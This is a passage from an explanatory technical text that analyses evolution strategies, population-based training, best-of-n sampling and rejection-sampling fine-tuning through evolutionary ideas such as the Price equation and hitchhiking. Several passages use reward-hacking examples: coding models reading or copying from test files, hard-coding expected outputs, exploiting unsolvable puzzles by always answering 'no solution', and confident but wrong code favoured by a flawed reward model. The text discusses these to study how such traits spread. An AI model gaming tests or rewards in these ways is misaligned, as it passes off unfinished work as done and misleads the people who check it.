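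Whether selection is for the trait itself must be judged separately for weights and behaviours. After a single round, a weight change that raised the score cannot be distinguished from one that happened to accompany it, as the second weight in the example showed. But the program perturbs each weight independently, much as an experimenter assigns treatments at random. If a weight has no effect on the score, its average movement over many possible draws is zero. Any consistent movement must therefore come from the weight's own effect on the score, unless low-rank perturbations have made its changes depend on those of other weights. Repeating the training with new random numbers would show which movements are consistent.

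Useful changes are harder to separate from chance ones in the final weights. Park and colleagues applied only the largest tenth of the weight changes to one of their base models and recovered about three quarters of the improvement. Selection may also have favoured smaller changes, because a large change is more likely than a small one to combine a useful push with a chance push in the same direction. The largest changes would therefore account for more than their share of the improvement even if the useful pushes were spread evenly across the weights.

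Independent perturbations don't provide this protection for behaviours, because one weight can influence many behaviours. If a weight change makes the coding model more likely both to read the test file and to copy from it, selection for reading will also spread copying, no matter how many candidates the program draws.

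## How population-based training copies better models over worse ones

Evolution strategies discard every candidate after each round. Population-based training keeps its successful models and copies them over weaker ones.

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced population-based training as a way to choose hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate that gradient descent does not adjust. Engineers can try many settings in parallel, which wastes computation on bad ones, or in successive runs, which takes a long time. The best settings may also change during a run. The method tests new settings on partly trained models while training continues.

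### The loop

Each member of the population has its own weights and its own settings, and goes through four steps again and again:

1. Train. Gradient descent updates the member's weights for a while, using its current settings.
2. Evaluate. The program scores the member, for example on held-out problems or by its recent results in a game.
3. Copy. If the member scores badly compared with the others, the program replaces its weights and settings with those of a better member. In one version, a member in the bottom fifth receives a copy of a random member of the top fifth.
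4. Mutate. The program changes the copied settings at random, for example by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2. Training then continues from the copied weights.

The score that determines which models are copied can differ from the loss that gradient descent reduces. Jaderberg and colleagues trained translation models by gradient descent on an ordinary loss, but copied models according to their BLEU score, a measure of translation quality that gradient descent usually cannot optimise directly. A trait can therefore spread because reducing the loss produces it within each model, or because models that have it score higher and are copied.

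On a set of navigation and memory tasks in a 3D environment, a population of 40 models reached 106 percent of human performance, compared with 93 percent for 40 separate runs with random settings. In a smaller test with 20 models and four of the tasks, the full method beat the separate runs on all four. Copying weights alone beat them on two tasks and did worse on the other two, and copying settings alone beat them on only one. Perhaps settings that suit one model's weights often don't suit another's.

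### Games, and the problem of greedy selection

Researchers soon applied the method to competitive games. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) described a population of agents that learned to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III and won more often than strong human players. A year later, AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft II in a league of continually adapting strategies and ranked above 99.8 percent of officially ranked humans, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) counts both among the successes of population-based training.

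The method has a known fault: it selects for immediate gains. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, demonstrated this with the learning rate. Lowering the rate usually makes a model more accurate straight away, but good schedules keep it high for much of the run. Because the program compares current scores, it copies the members that lowered their rate too early. Image classifiers trained on such a schedule reached 71.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, against 76.6 percent for a hand-tuned schedule. Accuracy rose to 76.5 percent when Dalibard and Jaderberg judged some members by how quickly copies of them improved under the settings that a later phase of training would use. Liang, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Evolutionary Population-Based Training*, met the same problem when they let loss functions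 evolve during training. Choices that sped up learning at the start were often bad at the end.

Like natural selection, population-based training favors traits that help now, whether or not they will help later. A trait of the final model may therefore have spread because it raised scores early in the run, even if it has since begun to lower them.

### Population-Based Post-Training

Xu and colleagues adapted the method to language models trained by reinforcement learning on a verifier's rewards. In most experiments, eight learners started from the same four-billion-weight Qwen model, and each trained for 66 hours on four processors. The comparison group was eight independent learners with the same starting model, processors and hours. Each learner trained only a small set of added weights, so the program had to copy only those.

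Settings affect how fast a learner works, so comparing everyone's latest scores would favour learners that had simply used more computing. The program instead compares a learner with the most recent version of each peer that had run for no longer than the learner itself. If the learner is among the worst two of the eight, the program checks how far it lags behind the best:

- If the gap is larger than both 5 percent of the best score and the standard deviation of the scores, the program replaces the learner.
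- If the gap is smaller than that but larger than both 2 percent of the best score and a tenth of the standard deviation, the learner keeps its weights and the program mutates its settings.
- Otherwise the learner carries on unchanged.

Suppose the best score is 78 and the standard deviation is 2. Replacement then requires a gap of more than 3.9 points, and mutation requires one of more than 1.56. These rules are stricter than those in earlier versions because replacing language models too often made the population too uniform.

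The program picks the donor at random from the three best current learners and up to ten older checkpoints (saved states of learners) that scored at least as well as the current best. The donor may therefore be an ancestor of the learner it replaces, or an earlier state of that same learner. The new copy receives the donor's weights and optimiser state. Its settings include the learning rate, the number of answers per problem, the reinforcement-learning objective and how often each kind of problem appears in training. For each setting, the program picks the donor's value or the replaced learner's with equal probability, which Xu and colleagues call crossover. It then changes each setting with a probability of 20 percent.

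The most complete results are for Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles in 35 families. The table gives accuracy, averaged over the last fifth of training, on test puzzles that were not used to choose learners. "Best" means the learner with the highest validation score. The poor settings included a higher learning rate and looser limits on how much an update could change the model.

| Method | Tuned settings, average | Tuned settings, best | Poor settings, average | Poor settings, best |
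|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 75.40 | 78.00 | 40.87 | 45.86 |
| Selection without mutation | 77.73 | 77.76 | 70.07 | 70.47 |
| Full method | 77.59 | 78.12 | 76.40 | 76.74 |

### What copying and mutation each contribute

Without mutation, all eight learners keep the same settings and differ only through chance events in training, so this arm of the experiment isolates the effect of copying weights. With tuned settings, copying raised the average by 2.3 points, but the best learner was no better than without copying. The average was bound to rise because the program kept replacing weak learners with copies of strong ones. An engineer who needed only one model could have trained eight independently, kept the best, and done just as well.

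With poor settings, choosing a winner at the end would not have been enough, since the best independent learner scored only 45.86. The independent learners improved at first and then got much worse. Copying from learners that were still doing well, or from checkpoints saved before a decline, let the population keep its gains and build on them. But the comparison somewhat favors copying, because engineers can also save checkpoints during independent training, and an early one would have scored higher than the final average.

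Mutation added another 6.3 points with poor settings and nothing with tuned ones. Xu and colleagues repeated the full method on a second benchmark, Nemotron, which mixes science, mathematics, programming and other tasks. The two populations trained this way averaged 60.57 and 59.76 percent, so differences of less than a point between methods mean little.

On Nemotron, the full method did much better than independent training, which averaged 49.28 percent. Letting learners mutate their settings during training, but never copy from one another, raised the average only to 52.19 percent, so most of the gain depended on copying. The best learner also scored higher under the full method, at 62.03 percent against 56.81. On the harder test set of AppWorld, where models write code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, the full method had the higher average (63.18 against 56.83), but its best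 learner scored lower than the best independent learner (64.24 against 68.35).

Xu and colleagues tested whether population-based training works merely by finding good settings, in which case the lineage of weights would not matter. They combined the final settings of the Nemotron population into one configuration, using medians for numerical settings and majority votes for the rest. They used it to train eight new learners independently from the base model. These learners did better than those with the original settings but worse than the population, so good final settings explain only part of the gain.

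The remaining part could come from the copied weights or from the changes in settings over time, because the new learners had neither. The changes in settings may matter. On Enigmata, the population's learning rate rose early and fell later. Replaying the best lineage's whole sequence of settings on new learners would separate the two sources. Dalibard and Jaderberg replayed schedules this way for their image classifiers.

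### One copy in the Price equation

Suppose four models score 70, 72, 74 and 80, so that their average is 74. The program copies the best over the worst. The four ancestors now have 0, 1, 1 and 2 descendants. The average number is 1, so these are also their values of w, relative fitness. The selection term is

Cov(w, z) = (0 × 70 + 1 × 72 + 1 × 74 + 2 × 80)/4 − 74 = 76.5 − 74 = 2.5.

Copying has added 2.5 points to the average. Gradient training then improves each model by 3 points. This gain belongs to the transmission term, which compares descendants with their own ancestors:

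E(w Δz) = (0 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3)/4 = 3.

The average rises by 5.5 points to 79.5. In the earlier example of large and small individuals, the transmission term cancelled the effect of selection. Here the transmission term adds to that effect, because it includes everything the models learn between copying steps. Learning can also raise the average further than copying can, because copying can never lift the average above the best existing model's score. Even if the program copied the model that scored 80 over all the others, the average would rise by only 6 points, and copying could not raise it again until training had made the copies differ.

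The calculation assumes that the scores are accurate. Suppose all four models are equally good, with a true accuracy of 74 percent, and their scores differ only by luck. The selection term for the measured score is still 2.5. But on average the next evaluation gives every model 74, so the two descendants of the model that scored 80 lose 6 points each, and the descendant of the one that scored 72 gains 2. The transmission term is then (1 × 2 + 1 × 0 − 2 × 6)/4 = −2.5, which cancels the apparent gain.

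### Noisy scores and few replacements

Luck of this kind is a concern in Xu and colleagues' experiments. The Enigmata validation set has 229 puzzles, and each learner answers every puzzle twice. At 77 percent accuracy, the standard error of a score is √(0.77 × 0.23/458), or about 2.0 points, if the 458 answers are independent. If learners always got both answers to a puzzle right or both wrong, the standard error would be about 2.8 points, because there would in effect be only 229 answers.

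If eight equally good learners had independent errors of 2.0 points, their highest and lowest scores would typically differ by 5.7 points, which is more than the gap of about 4 points at which the program replaces a learner. The true effect of noise is smaller, because all the learners answer the same puzzles and so share part of the error. Still, by the end of the run with tuned settings, the learners with the highest and lowest validation scores differed by only 1.1 points on the test puzzles. Late replacements were probably often due to chance, unless a learner had temporarily collapsed.

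Old checkpoints make the problem worse. The program evaluates the population more than a thousand times in a run and admits an old checkpoint as a donor only if it scored at least as well as the current best learner, so checkpoints with lucky scores are more likely to qualify. One version of Jaderberg and colleagues' method guarded against luck by copying a model only if a statistical test showed that its recent results were better. Liang and colleagues warn that selection on noisy scores can also fit the population to the quirks of the validation set.

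There are also few replacements. Xu and colleagues counted 82 in the population of eight, or about ten per learner, while each learner went through roughly 330 rounds of reinforcement learning. Few biologists would expect ten generations of selection among eight individuals to produce anything complicated. Gradient training made most of the changes to the learners, and selection occasionally redirected it.

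Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their populations and found that all the final models in each descended from a single initial model. They attribute this partly to greedy selection. But in a small closed population, chance alone would eventually produce the same result. If the program copied randomly chosen members over one another in a population of eight, all eight would descend from one founder after an average of 49 replacements, or (8 − 1)². Every model could then have inherited a trait from this founder even if the trait never raised a score. Common ancestry alone therefore does not show that selection favoured the founder's traits.

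Larger populations reduce the role of chance. With ten members, Jaderberg and colleagues' method did worse than separate runs on the Atari game Amidar (1,511 points against 1,742), but with 80 members it did better (3,018 against 2,055). Xu and colleagues also tried 16 learners on Enigmata, and the highest test score of any learner rose from 79.36 to 80.96 percent. A large population is also useful because random mutation searches inefficiently for good settings, according to *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL* (Parker-Holder, Desai and colleagues, 2021).

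### Inheriting what a model has learned

A copied model inherits what its donor learned, because training changes the same weights that the program copies. A child, by contrast, does not inherit the French that its parents learned at school. The idea that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during life is associated with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, and Jaderberg and colleagues mention earlier "Lamarckian" algorithms that worked similarly to theirs.

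A process with Lamarckian inheritance can still produce adaptations, because heredity requires only that descendants resemble their ancestors, however the ancestors acquired their traits. But Lamarckian inheritance makes the cause of a trait harder to identify. Suppose all eight learners in a population write expected outputs into their code. One may have discovered the trick and passed it on through copying, or each may have learned it separately because it earned reward. In the second case, selection among models contributed nothing, and the whole change belongs to the transmission term.

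Xu and colleagues found an error in Enigmata and corrected it before their main experiments. About half of the sliding puzzles in one family were unsolvable by mistake, so a model that always answered "no solution" earned about half of that family's score. This trick would have been much more likely to spread by reinforcement learning within each model than by selection among models. Reinforcement learning would have rewarded the answer on every unsolvable board. But if the 35 families were equally common, a model that went from solving none of these puzzles to using the trick would have gained only about 1.4 points overall, which is less than the noise in a validation score and too little to trigger a replacement by itself.

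### Hitchhiking

The trick could also have spread by accident because a learner that had it scored well for other reasons. Biologists call this hitchhiking. A gene variant with no benefit of its own can become common because it lies close to a favoured variant on the same chromosome. Sexual reproduction eventually separates such variants by shuffling pieces of the parents' chromosomes. Without this shuffling, in organisms that reproduce by cloning, the rest of the genome spreads along with a favoured variant.

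Population-based training copies a model's weights, so all of its traits are copied together. Suppose that in the earlier example, only the model that scored 80 has a habit of reading the test file. Copying that model over the worst one raises the share of models with the habit from a quarter to a half, whether or not the habit raised its score. Every other trait unique to that model spreads by the same amount. Only later training can separate these traits, by changing one and leaving another alone.

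Hitchhiking requires differences between members of the population, so it cannot explain a trait that every member inherited from the base model. It is most plausible as an explanation for a trait that one lineage picked up early.

Settings can hitchhike too, although crossover mixes them, which weakens the links between them. In the Enigmata run with poor settings, the upper clipping limit, which restricts how much an update can raise an answer's probability, started at 0.002, five times the hand-tuned value. By the end, the median had risen further from that value, to 0.0042. But six of the eight learners had by then switched to a training objective that doesn't use this limit. The limit no longer affected their scores, so it could drift or spread along with useful settings. An engineer who concluded that the higher limit improves training would be making the mistake that Gould and Lewontin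 criticised.

### Evolving weights without gradients

Populations of models can also evolve without gradient training between the selection steps. In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) first used gradient descent to fine-tune ten copies of a two-billion-weight model, each on a different kind of data. Their method, GENOME, then changed the weights only by mixing and mutation. GENOME keeps a population of separate models, whereas an evolution strategy averages altered copies into one parent.

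The program starts with a population of ten models, each a random mixture of two specialists. In each of ten rounds, it creates offspring from pairs of models, choosing better models as parents more often, and adds small random changes to about a fifth of the weights in some models. It scores the models on 200 problems and keeps a fixed share of the best. It fills the remaining places by a lottery in which a model's chance is proportional to its score. The lottery is a weak form of selection, since a model that scores 50 is only 1.11 times as likely to win a place as one that scores 45.

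On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, GENOME reached 49.3 percent accuracy, compared with 40.8 percent for the best original specialist. Selection on a harder mathematics set also produced a correlated response, raising GSM8K accuracy to 46.3 percent even though no GSM8K problem had contributed to the selection score.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a control that Xu and colleagues did not, in which the program chose survivors at random. They used an extended version of the method, in which models also move towards the best member's changes and the top three models answer together. Random survival reduced GSM8K accuracy from 51.2 to 45.0 percent, while removing mutation reduced it only to 49.5 percent and removing the mixing of parents to 48.9 percent. Choosing survivors by score therefore improved accuracy, and random mutation was not the main source of improvement. Much of the useful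 variation must have come from the specialists, which acquired it through gradient descent. The effect of selection may be larger than the control suggests, because the published procedure also uses scores to choose parents, and the control may have left this in place.

GENOME mixes parents by taking a weighted average of their weights, with the same proportions throughout the model. Zhang and colleagues compare this to crossover between chromosomes, but chromosomal crossover passes on some stretches of DNA from one parent and some from the other, so an offspring can receive a parent's useful variant without the harmful one next to it. Averaging gives the offspring a diluted version of both. GENOME therefore creates new combinations of whole models but does little to separate the traits within a model. Mutation can separate them in principle, since it alters a random subset of weights, but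 there is little opportunity for this in ten rounds.

### The five premises

Population-based training meets the condition of variation, though a donor and its copy start out the same and differ only as they train separately. The variation is also far from random, because gradient descent pushes every learner towards higher reward. In Xu and colleagues' selection-only experiment, chance events in training still made the learners different enough for copying to help.

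Differential retention holds more literally in population-based training than in evolution strategies, because the program deletes some models and copies others. But it does this rarely, and only when the models' overall scores differ by a large amount. A trait that always raises the score by one point may therefore make no difference to which models the program keeps.

A copy is almost identical to its donor at first and inherits everything the donor has learned. Further training can then erase an inherited trait, especially if it lowers the reward.

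Population-based training meets the accumulation condition because each copy continues training from the point its donor had reached. The poor-settings experiment is the best evidence that this matters, since no independent learner came close to the population's final accuracy. But gradient training produces most of what accumulates. A complex trait in the final model could have arisen through many small learned steps within one lineage, with selection only keeping that lineage going.

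Of the conditions for adaptation, population-based training does least to ensure selection for the trait itself. An evolution strategy varies each weight independently, whereas population-based training makes a few dozen choices between whole models, each with many traits. A trait that spreads in one run may have been useful, lucky or merely present in a useful model. New runs with different random seeds would help to distinguish these explanations, because a trait that was merely present in a useful model should not keep spreading in run after run. Even a trait that returns in every run could be one that gradient descent produces in each model separately, so the new runs would need a comparison group that trains without copying.

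## How best-of-n sampling picks one answer from many

Unlike evolution strategies and population-based training, best-of-n sampling selects among answers and leaves the model's weights alone. For each prompt, a program goes through three steps:

1. It draws n answers independently from the policy, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. It scores each answer, usually with a reward model, which is a neural network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer.
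3. It returns the answer with the highest score and discards the rest.

Developers use the method in two ways. The first is in deployment, where the winning answer goes straight to the user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as using the reward model to rerank answers rather than to train on them. This use needs no extra training, but the model has to write n answers for every reply. The second use is to make training data, and a winning answer can affect the model only in this use. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) mentions, for example, that Meta fine-tuned its Llama 2 model on winning answers.

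### The distribution of the winner

Suppose that scores are continuous, so that ties never happen. Let an answer's rank, u, be the share of the policy's answers that score lower. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a rank below u only if all n do, and the probability of this is uⁿ. Differentiating gives n·uⁿ⁻¹ as the density of the winner's rank. If π(y) is the policy's density for an answer y of rank u(y), the density of y as a winner is therefore

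πₙ(y) = n · u(y)ⁿ⁻¹ · π(y).

With n = 16, best-of-n sampling is 16 times as likely as the policy to produce the top answer, but only about 1/2,000 as likely to produce an answer of median rank.

The win rate is the probability that the winner scores higher than one fresh answer from the policy. Among n + 1 random answers, each is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one beats the other n with probability 1/(n + 1). The win rate is therefore n/(n + 1).

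The KL divergence from the policy is the average, over winners, of log(πₙ/π), which equals log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u over winners is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | Win rate | KL divergence | Winners from the policy's top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 34% |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 | 81% |
| 64 | 0.98 | 3.17 | 99.9% |

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) proved in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that, for the same KL divergence, even the best possible policy improves on the win rate of best-of-n sampling by less than one percentage point. The formula for πₙ shows that best-of-n sampling does not change the proportions among answers of equal rank. A trait unrelated to the score is therefore, on average, as common among winners as among the policy's answers in general.

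Researchers had often treated the KL formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. It can be too high because language models write discrete text, so the same answer can turn up twice and different answers can tie. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output with probability 1/2ⁿ. The KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, because further draws change nothing once the better output is in the batch, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the policy has so many possible answers that duplicates are rare. It can be far too high for questions such as "What is the capital of France?", where a few answers have most of the probability.

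The stated win rate is also an upper bound. In the two-output example, the actual rate levels off at 0.75 if a tie counts as half a win. Ties are also common when a verifier only passes or fails each answer.

### When the score is flawed

So far, "better" has meant only "higher-scoring". Suppose a company uses a reward model to choose among a coding model's solutions to a hard problem. Of the solutions the coding model writes, 69 percent are obviously broken and score 1, 30 percent are correct and score 2, and 1 percent are wrong but have long, confident comments and score 3. Best-of-n returns a correct solution when the batch contains at least one correct solution and none that score 3, which happens with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ.

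| n | Correct | Wrong but overrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 4 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 88% | 10% |
| 16 | 85% | 15% |
| 64 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 8% | 92% |

Up to n = 10, the extra draws mostly replace broken solutions with correct ones, but after that they mostly replace correct solutions with ones that the reward model scores too highly. The reward model gives the wrong score to only one solution in a hundred, but a large enough batch will almost always contain such a solution.

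This decline is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, picked answers by the proxy's score, and checked the gold score of the winners. The gold score first rose and then fell, following

R = d(α − βd),

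where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants for a given proxy. The peak is at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then successfully tested it up to 60,000.

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true score. With equal variances, the expected true score rises by half of any gain in the proxy score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have some other distribution or the proxy must also fail in some other way.

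Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, identify one way this can happen. Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers have a lower mean μw but a larger standard deviation σw. With few draws, the higher mean gives correct answers the advantage. With many draws, only the extreme scores matter, and these come from the wrong answers. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

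n = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)].

If correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1, over-optimisation begins at about n = 7 when the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, and at about n = 3,000 when it is 1.25. A modest difference in spread can therefore decide whether over-optimisation matters in practice.

Accuracy can also fall at large n when answers are objectively right or wrong. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a three-billion-weight Llama model and found that accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3 percent and dropped to 71.5 percent at n = 512. On a set of hard reasoning problems, it dropped from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. They attribute the drop to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. When they subtracted a penalty for such answers from the score, GSM8K accuracy at n = 512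 was 81.1 percent. But choosing the most typical answer, without using the reward model, also reached a higher peak accuracy than choosing by the reward model's score on all three of their benchmarks. This suggests that their reward model was weak, and a better one might not cause such a steep fall.

More preference data helps, but slowly. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated Gao's experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion weights and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about a quarter. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

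### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-n sampling draws the same n answers but picks one at random, giving an answer with score r a weight of exp(r/λ), where the temperature λ is positive. As λ approaches 0, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. As λ grows, the n answers become equally likely to be picked, so the method approaches sampling from the original policy π. With λ = 1, three answers that score 1, 2 and 3 have chances of 9, 24 and 67 percent. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, proved that, for a fixed λ, the resulting policy approaches one proportional to π(y)exp(r(y)/λ) as n increases, and the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The policy it approaches is also the ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence.

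Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analysed the regret of ordinary and soft best-of-n, meaning how far the true score falls short of the best achievable. For ordinary best-of-n with unlimited draws, their upper bound on regret is proportional to the largest error the proxy makes on any answer. The bound for the soft version replaces that maximum with an average that gives extra weight to large errors, and adds a term for not always taking the top answer. Softening can therefore improve the guarantee when the proxy is bad, and weakens it when the proxy is perfect. A smaller upper bound does not prove that actual regret is lower, but in their experiment with a one-billion-weight model, softening did reduce the damage from a weak reward model at large n.

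In the coding example, with unlimited draws, soft best-of-n with λ = 0.5 returns a correct solution 64 percent of the time, whereas ordinary best-of-n almost never does. But ordinary best-of-n with only ten draws is correct 88 percent of the time. Softening limits the harm from a poorly chosen n, but a company that can measure accuracy may do better by using ordinary best-of-n and tuning n.

### Why a winning answer leaves no descendants

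With n = 64, nearly half of the solutions that reach users in the coding example are confident nonsense. This bias comes from how the program chooses among solutions, and the model has not acquired a trait, though users might reasonably say that the product has a bad habit. The policy still writes such solutions one time in a hundred, as it did before the company added selection. If the company set n to 1, the excess would vanish at once, without retraining.

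Best-of-n sampling involves both variation and culling, but the winning answer doesn't influence the next batch, which comes from the same distribution whichever answer won. This makes best-of-n a sieve, because no new variation comes from the survivors. It is even further from evolution than Godfrey-Smith's example of a population that a disease culls without anyone reproducing, because the culling there at least changes the population that remains.

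Best-of-n sampling also can't return an answer that the policy couldn't write. The probability that it returns an answer y, πₙ(y), is at most n times the probability that the policy writes y in a single sample, π(y). With n = 64, a scheme that the policy would write once in a million answers to a prompt has at most a 64 in a million chance of being returned. If users often see an elaborate trick for detecting tests, best-of-n may explain its frequency, but not how the model became able to write it.

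When best-of-n sampling is used in a conversation, the winning answer becomes part of the text that the model reads before its next reply. If that answer hard-codes an expected output, later answers may copy the approach. This is a kind of inheritance, but it passes through the conversation rather than the model's weights, and it ends when the conversation does.

The other case is a variant that selects piece by piece. The program draws several versions of the next stretch of text, keeps the best one, and continues from there. Each piece builds on those already kept, much like Arthur's lock when each correct letter stays in place. Beirami and colleagues report that this variant generally achieves similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many draws. It requires scoring unfinished answers, and those scores may be less reliable. Selection accumulates within each answer,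 but the next answer starts again from the unchanged policy.

### Training a model to imitate the winners

The situation changes when developers train the model on the winners. Gui and colleagues wanted a model that would write a best-of-n answer in a single draw, instead of writing n answers each time. With unlimited data, fine-tuning the model on winning answers would reproduce πₙ exactly, but in their experiments it barely improved on the original model.

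They therefore also used the worst answer in each batch. For perfect imitation of best-of-n, they calculated how much the log of the probability ratio between the best and worst answers should rise, on average:

(n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

For n = 8, the target is about 18.1. Training towards it made much better use of the data, but it controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the best and worst answers. The model can reach the target by making both answers less likely, as long as the worst one's probability falls more. The lost probability tended to go to very long answers. Gui and colleagues' final method, BoNBoN, combines both kinds of training so that the winning answers stay probable.

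The BoNBoN experiments used a 2.8-billion-weight model on dialogue and summarisation tasks. BoNBoN came close to the win rate of actual best-of-n sampling with little change in answer length, whereas other training methods with similar win rates nearly doubled the average length. The experiments treated a reward model's preferences as the truth, so they show that a model can learn to imitate winning answers, but not what happens when the reward model's scores are wrong.

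In the coding example, a model trained to imitate best-of-64 perfectly would write confident nonsense in 47 percent of single draws. It would then have the habit that users had wrongly attributed to it, and setting n to 1 would no longer help. Because the reward model selected those solutions for their comments, the comments would now be a simple adaptation.

The very long answers, by contrast, arose while the model was learning from the best-of-n winners. The winners themselves were not much longer than ordinary answers, so selection did not favour length. The extra length therefore belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation, and an engineer who found it in the finished model would be wrong to blame the reward model.

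### The five premises

How much the candidates vary depends on the prompt. A difficult programming problem may produce n different solutions, but a simple factual question may produce the same answer every time, leaving nothing to select between.

Differential retention is stricter in best-of-n sampling than in methods that select among models, because only one answer in n survives. The formula for πₙ gives the exact advantage of each rank. Chance also affects which answers are in a batch, but its effects can't build up as drift does, because each batch is sampled from the same policy.

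Best-of-n sampling with a fixed policy has no heredity, because the selected answers don't affect later ones. Without heredity, improvements can't accumulate. Raising n from 8 to 64 makes the selection stricter but doesn't add a second round. Training the policy to imitate the selected answers provides heredity, but a single round of imitation doesn't provide accumulation.

Selection for a trait is easier to establish in best-of-n sampling than in population-based training, because the program can save every losing answer with its score. An engineer can also delete the confident comments from a winning solution and score it again. If it then loses, there was selection for the comments in that batch. The comments are still not an adaptation of the model, because best-of-n sampling has no heredity.

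## How rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model on its accepted answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning filters a model's answers much as best-of-n sampling does, and then trains the model on the answers that get through. One round has three steps:

1. The program samples several answers to each prompt from the model.
2. A verifier checks every answer. The program keeps the ones that pass or, if the scores are graded, the ones that score highest.
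3. Gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to make the kept answers more probable, as it would with examples that people had written.

The program discards the answers it does not accept. Developers can repeat the round with new answers from the trained model, but the question of what a selected answer passes on arises even after one round.

### Choices within a round

Sampling more answers per prompt lets the model learn from more prompts. Let V be the pass rate, the probability that a single answer to a given prompt passes. At least one of M answers then passes with probability 1 − (1 − V)^M. If V is 5 percent, four samples include an accepted answer 19 percent of the time, and 64 samples include one 96 percent of the time. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, drew four answers per prompt. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, drew 192,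 and even then five of the hundred prompts in one training set had no accepted answer.

A yes-or-no verifier separates accepted answers from rejected ones, but with graded scores, developers must choose which answers to accept. They can keep the few highest-scoring answers to each prompt, which produces examples even when every answer is bad, or keep only answers above a fixed score, which may leave hard prompts without examples.

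Models repeat answers, so removing duplicates can change the mix of training examples. Suppose 100 accepted answers to a prompt consist of 90 copies of one short guess and ten different worked solutions. The guess makes up 90 percent of the examples if the program keeps the copies, but only one in eleven if it removes exact duplicates, as Chaudhry did.

Developers also choose which weights each round of training starts from. Xiong and colleagues' version, which they call RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), continues from the current model. They contrast it with STaR, a similar method from 2022 that restarts from the original pretrained model in every round.

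Companies now combine rejection-sampling fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did so for its reasoning model R1, and Tencent followed its example with a model for robots and other agents in the physical world. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent's report on that model, places the method between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model produced by the first stage was good at reasoning, and Tencent used it to generate four answers to each question. Tencent kept an answer only if its score passed a threshold for that type of task and its reasoning passed a check by a second language model. It also favoured questions on which the remaining answers agreed. This left about a million examples.

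Tencent trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these examples, mixed with ordinary short answers, because further training of the reasoning model would have kept its narrow range of outputs. The second stage of reinforcement learning started from this copy.

### The gradient of the log pass rate

For a single prompt and a yes-or-no verifier, the effect of the first training step has a simple form. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y. The pass rate V is the sum of π(y) over all the answers that the verifier would accept. An accepted answer is therefore y with probability π(y)/V. Training on y moves the weights in the direction ∇log π(y), which equals ∇π(y)/π(y). Averaging over accepted answers gives

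Σ (π(y)/V) · ∇log π(y) = (1/V) Σ ∇π(y) = ∇V/V = ∇log V.

The expected first step is therefore the gradient of the logarithm of the pass rate V. This holds only for the first step because the model then changes, while the examples still come from its earlier state. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the result is exact if the program keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of accepted answers. If the program instead draws M answers and skips the prompt when none passes, the expected step is multiplied by 1 − (1 − V)^M, a factor that *ANCORA* (2026) also gives. With 16 samples and a pass rate of 1 percent, this factor is about 0.15.

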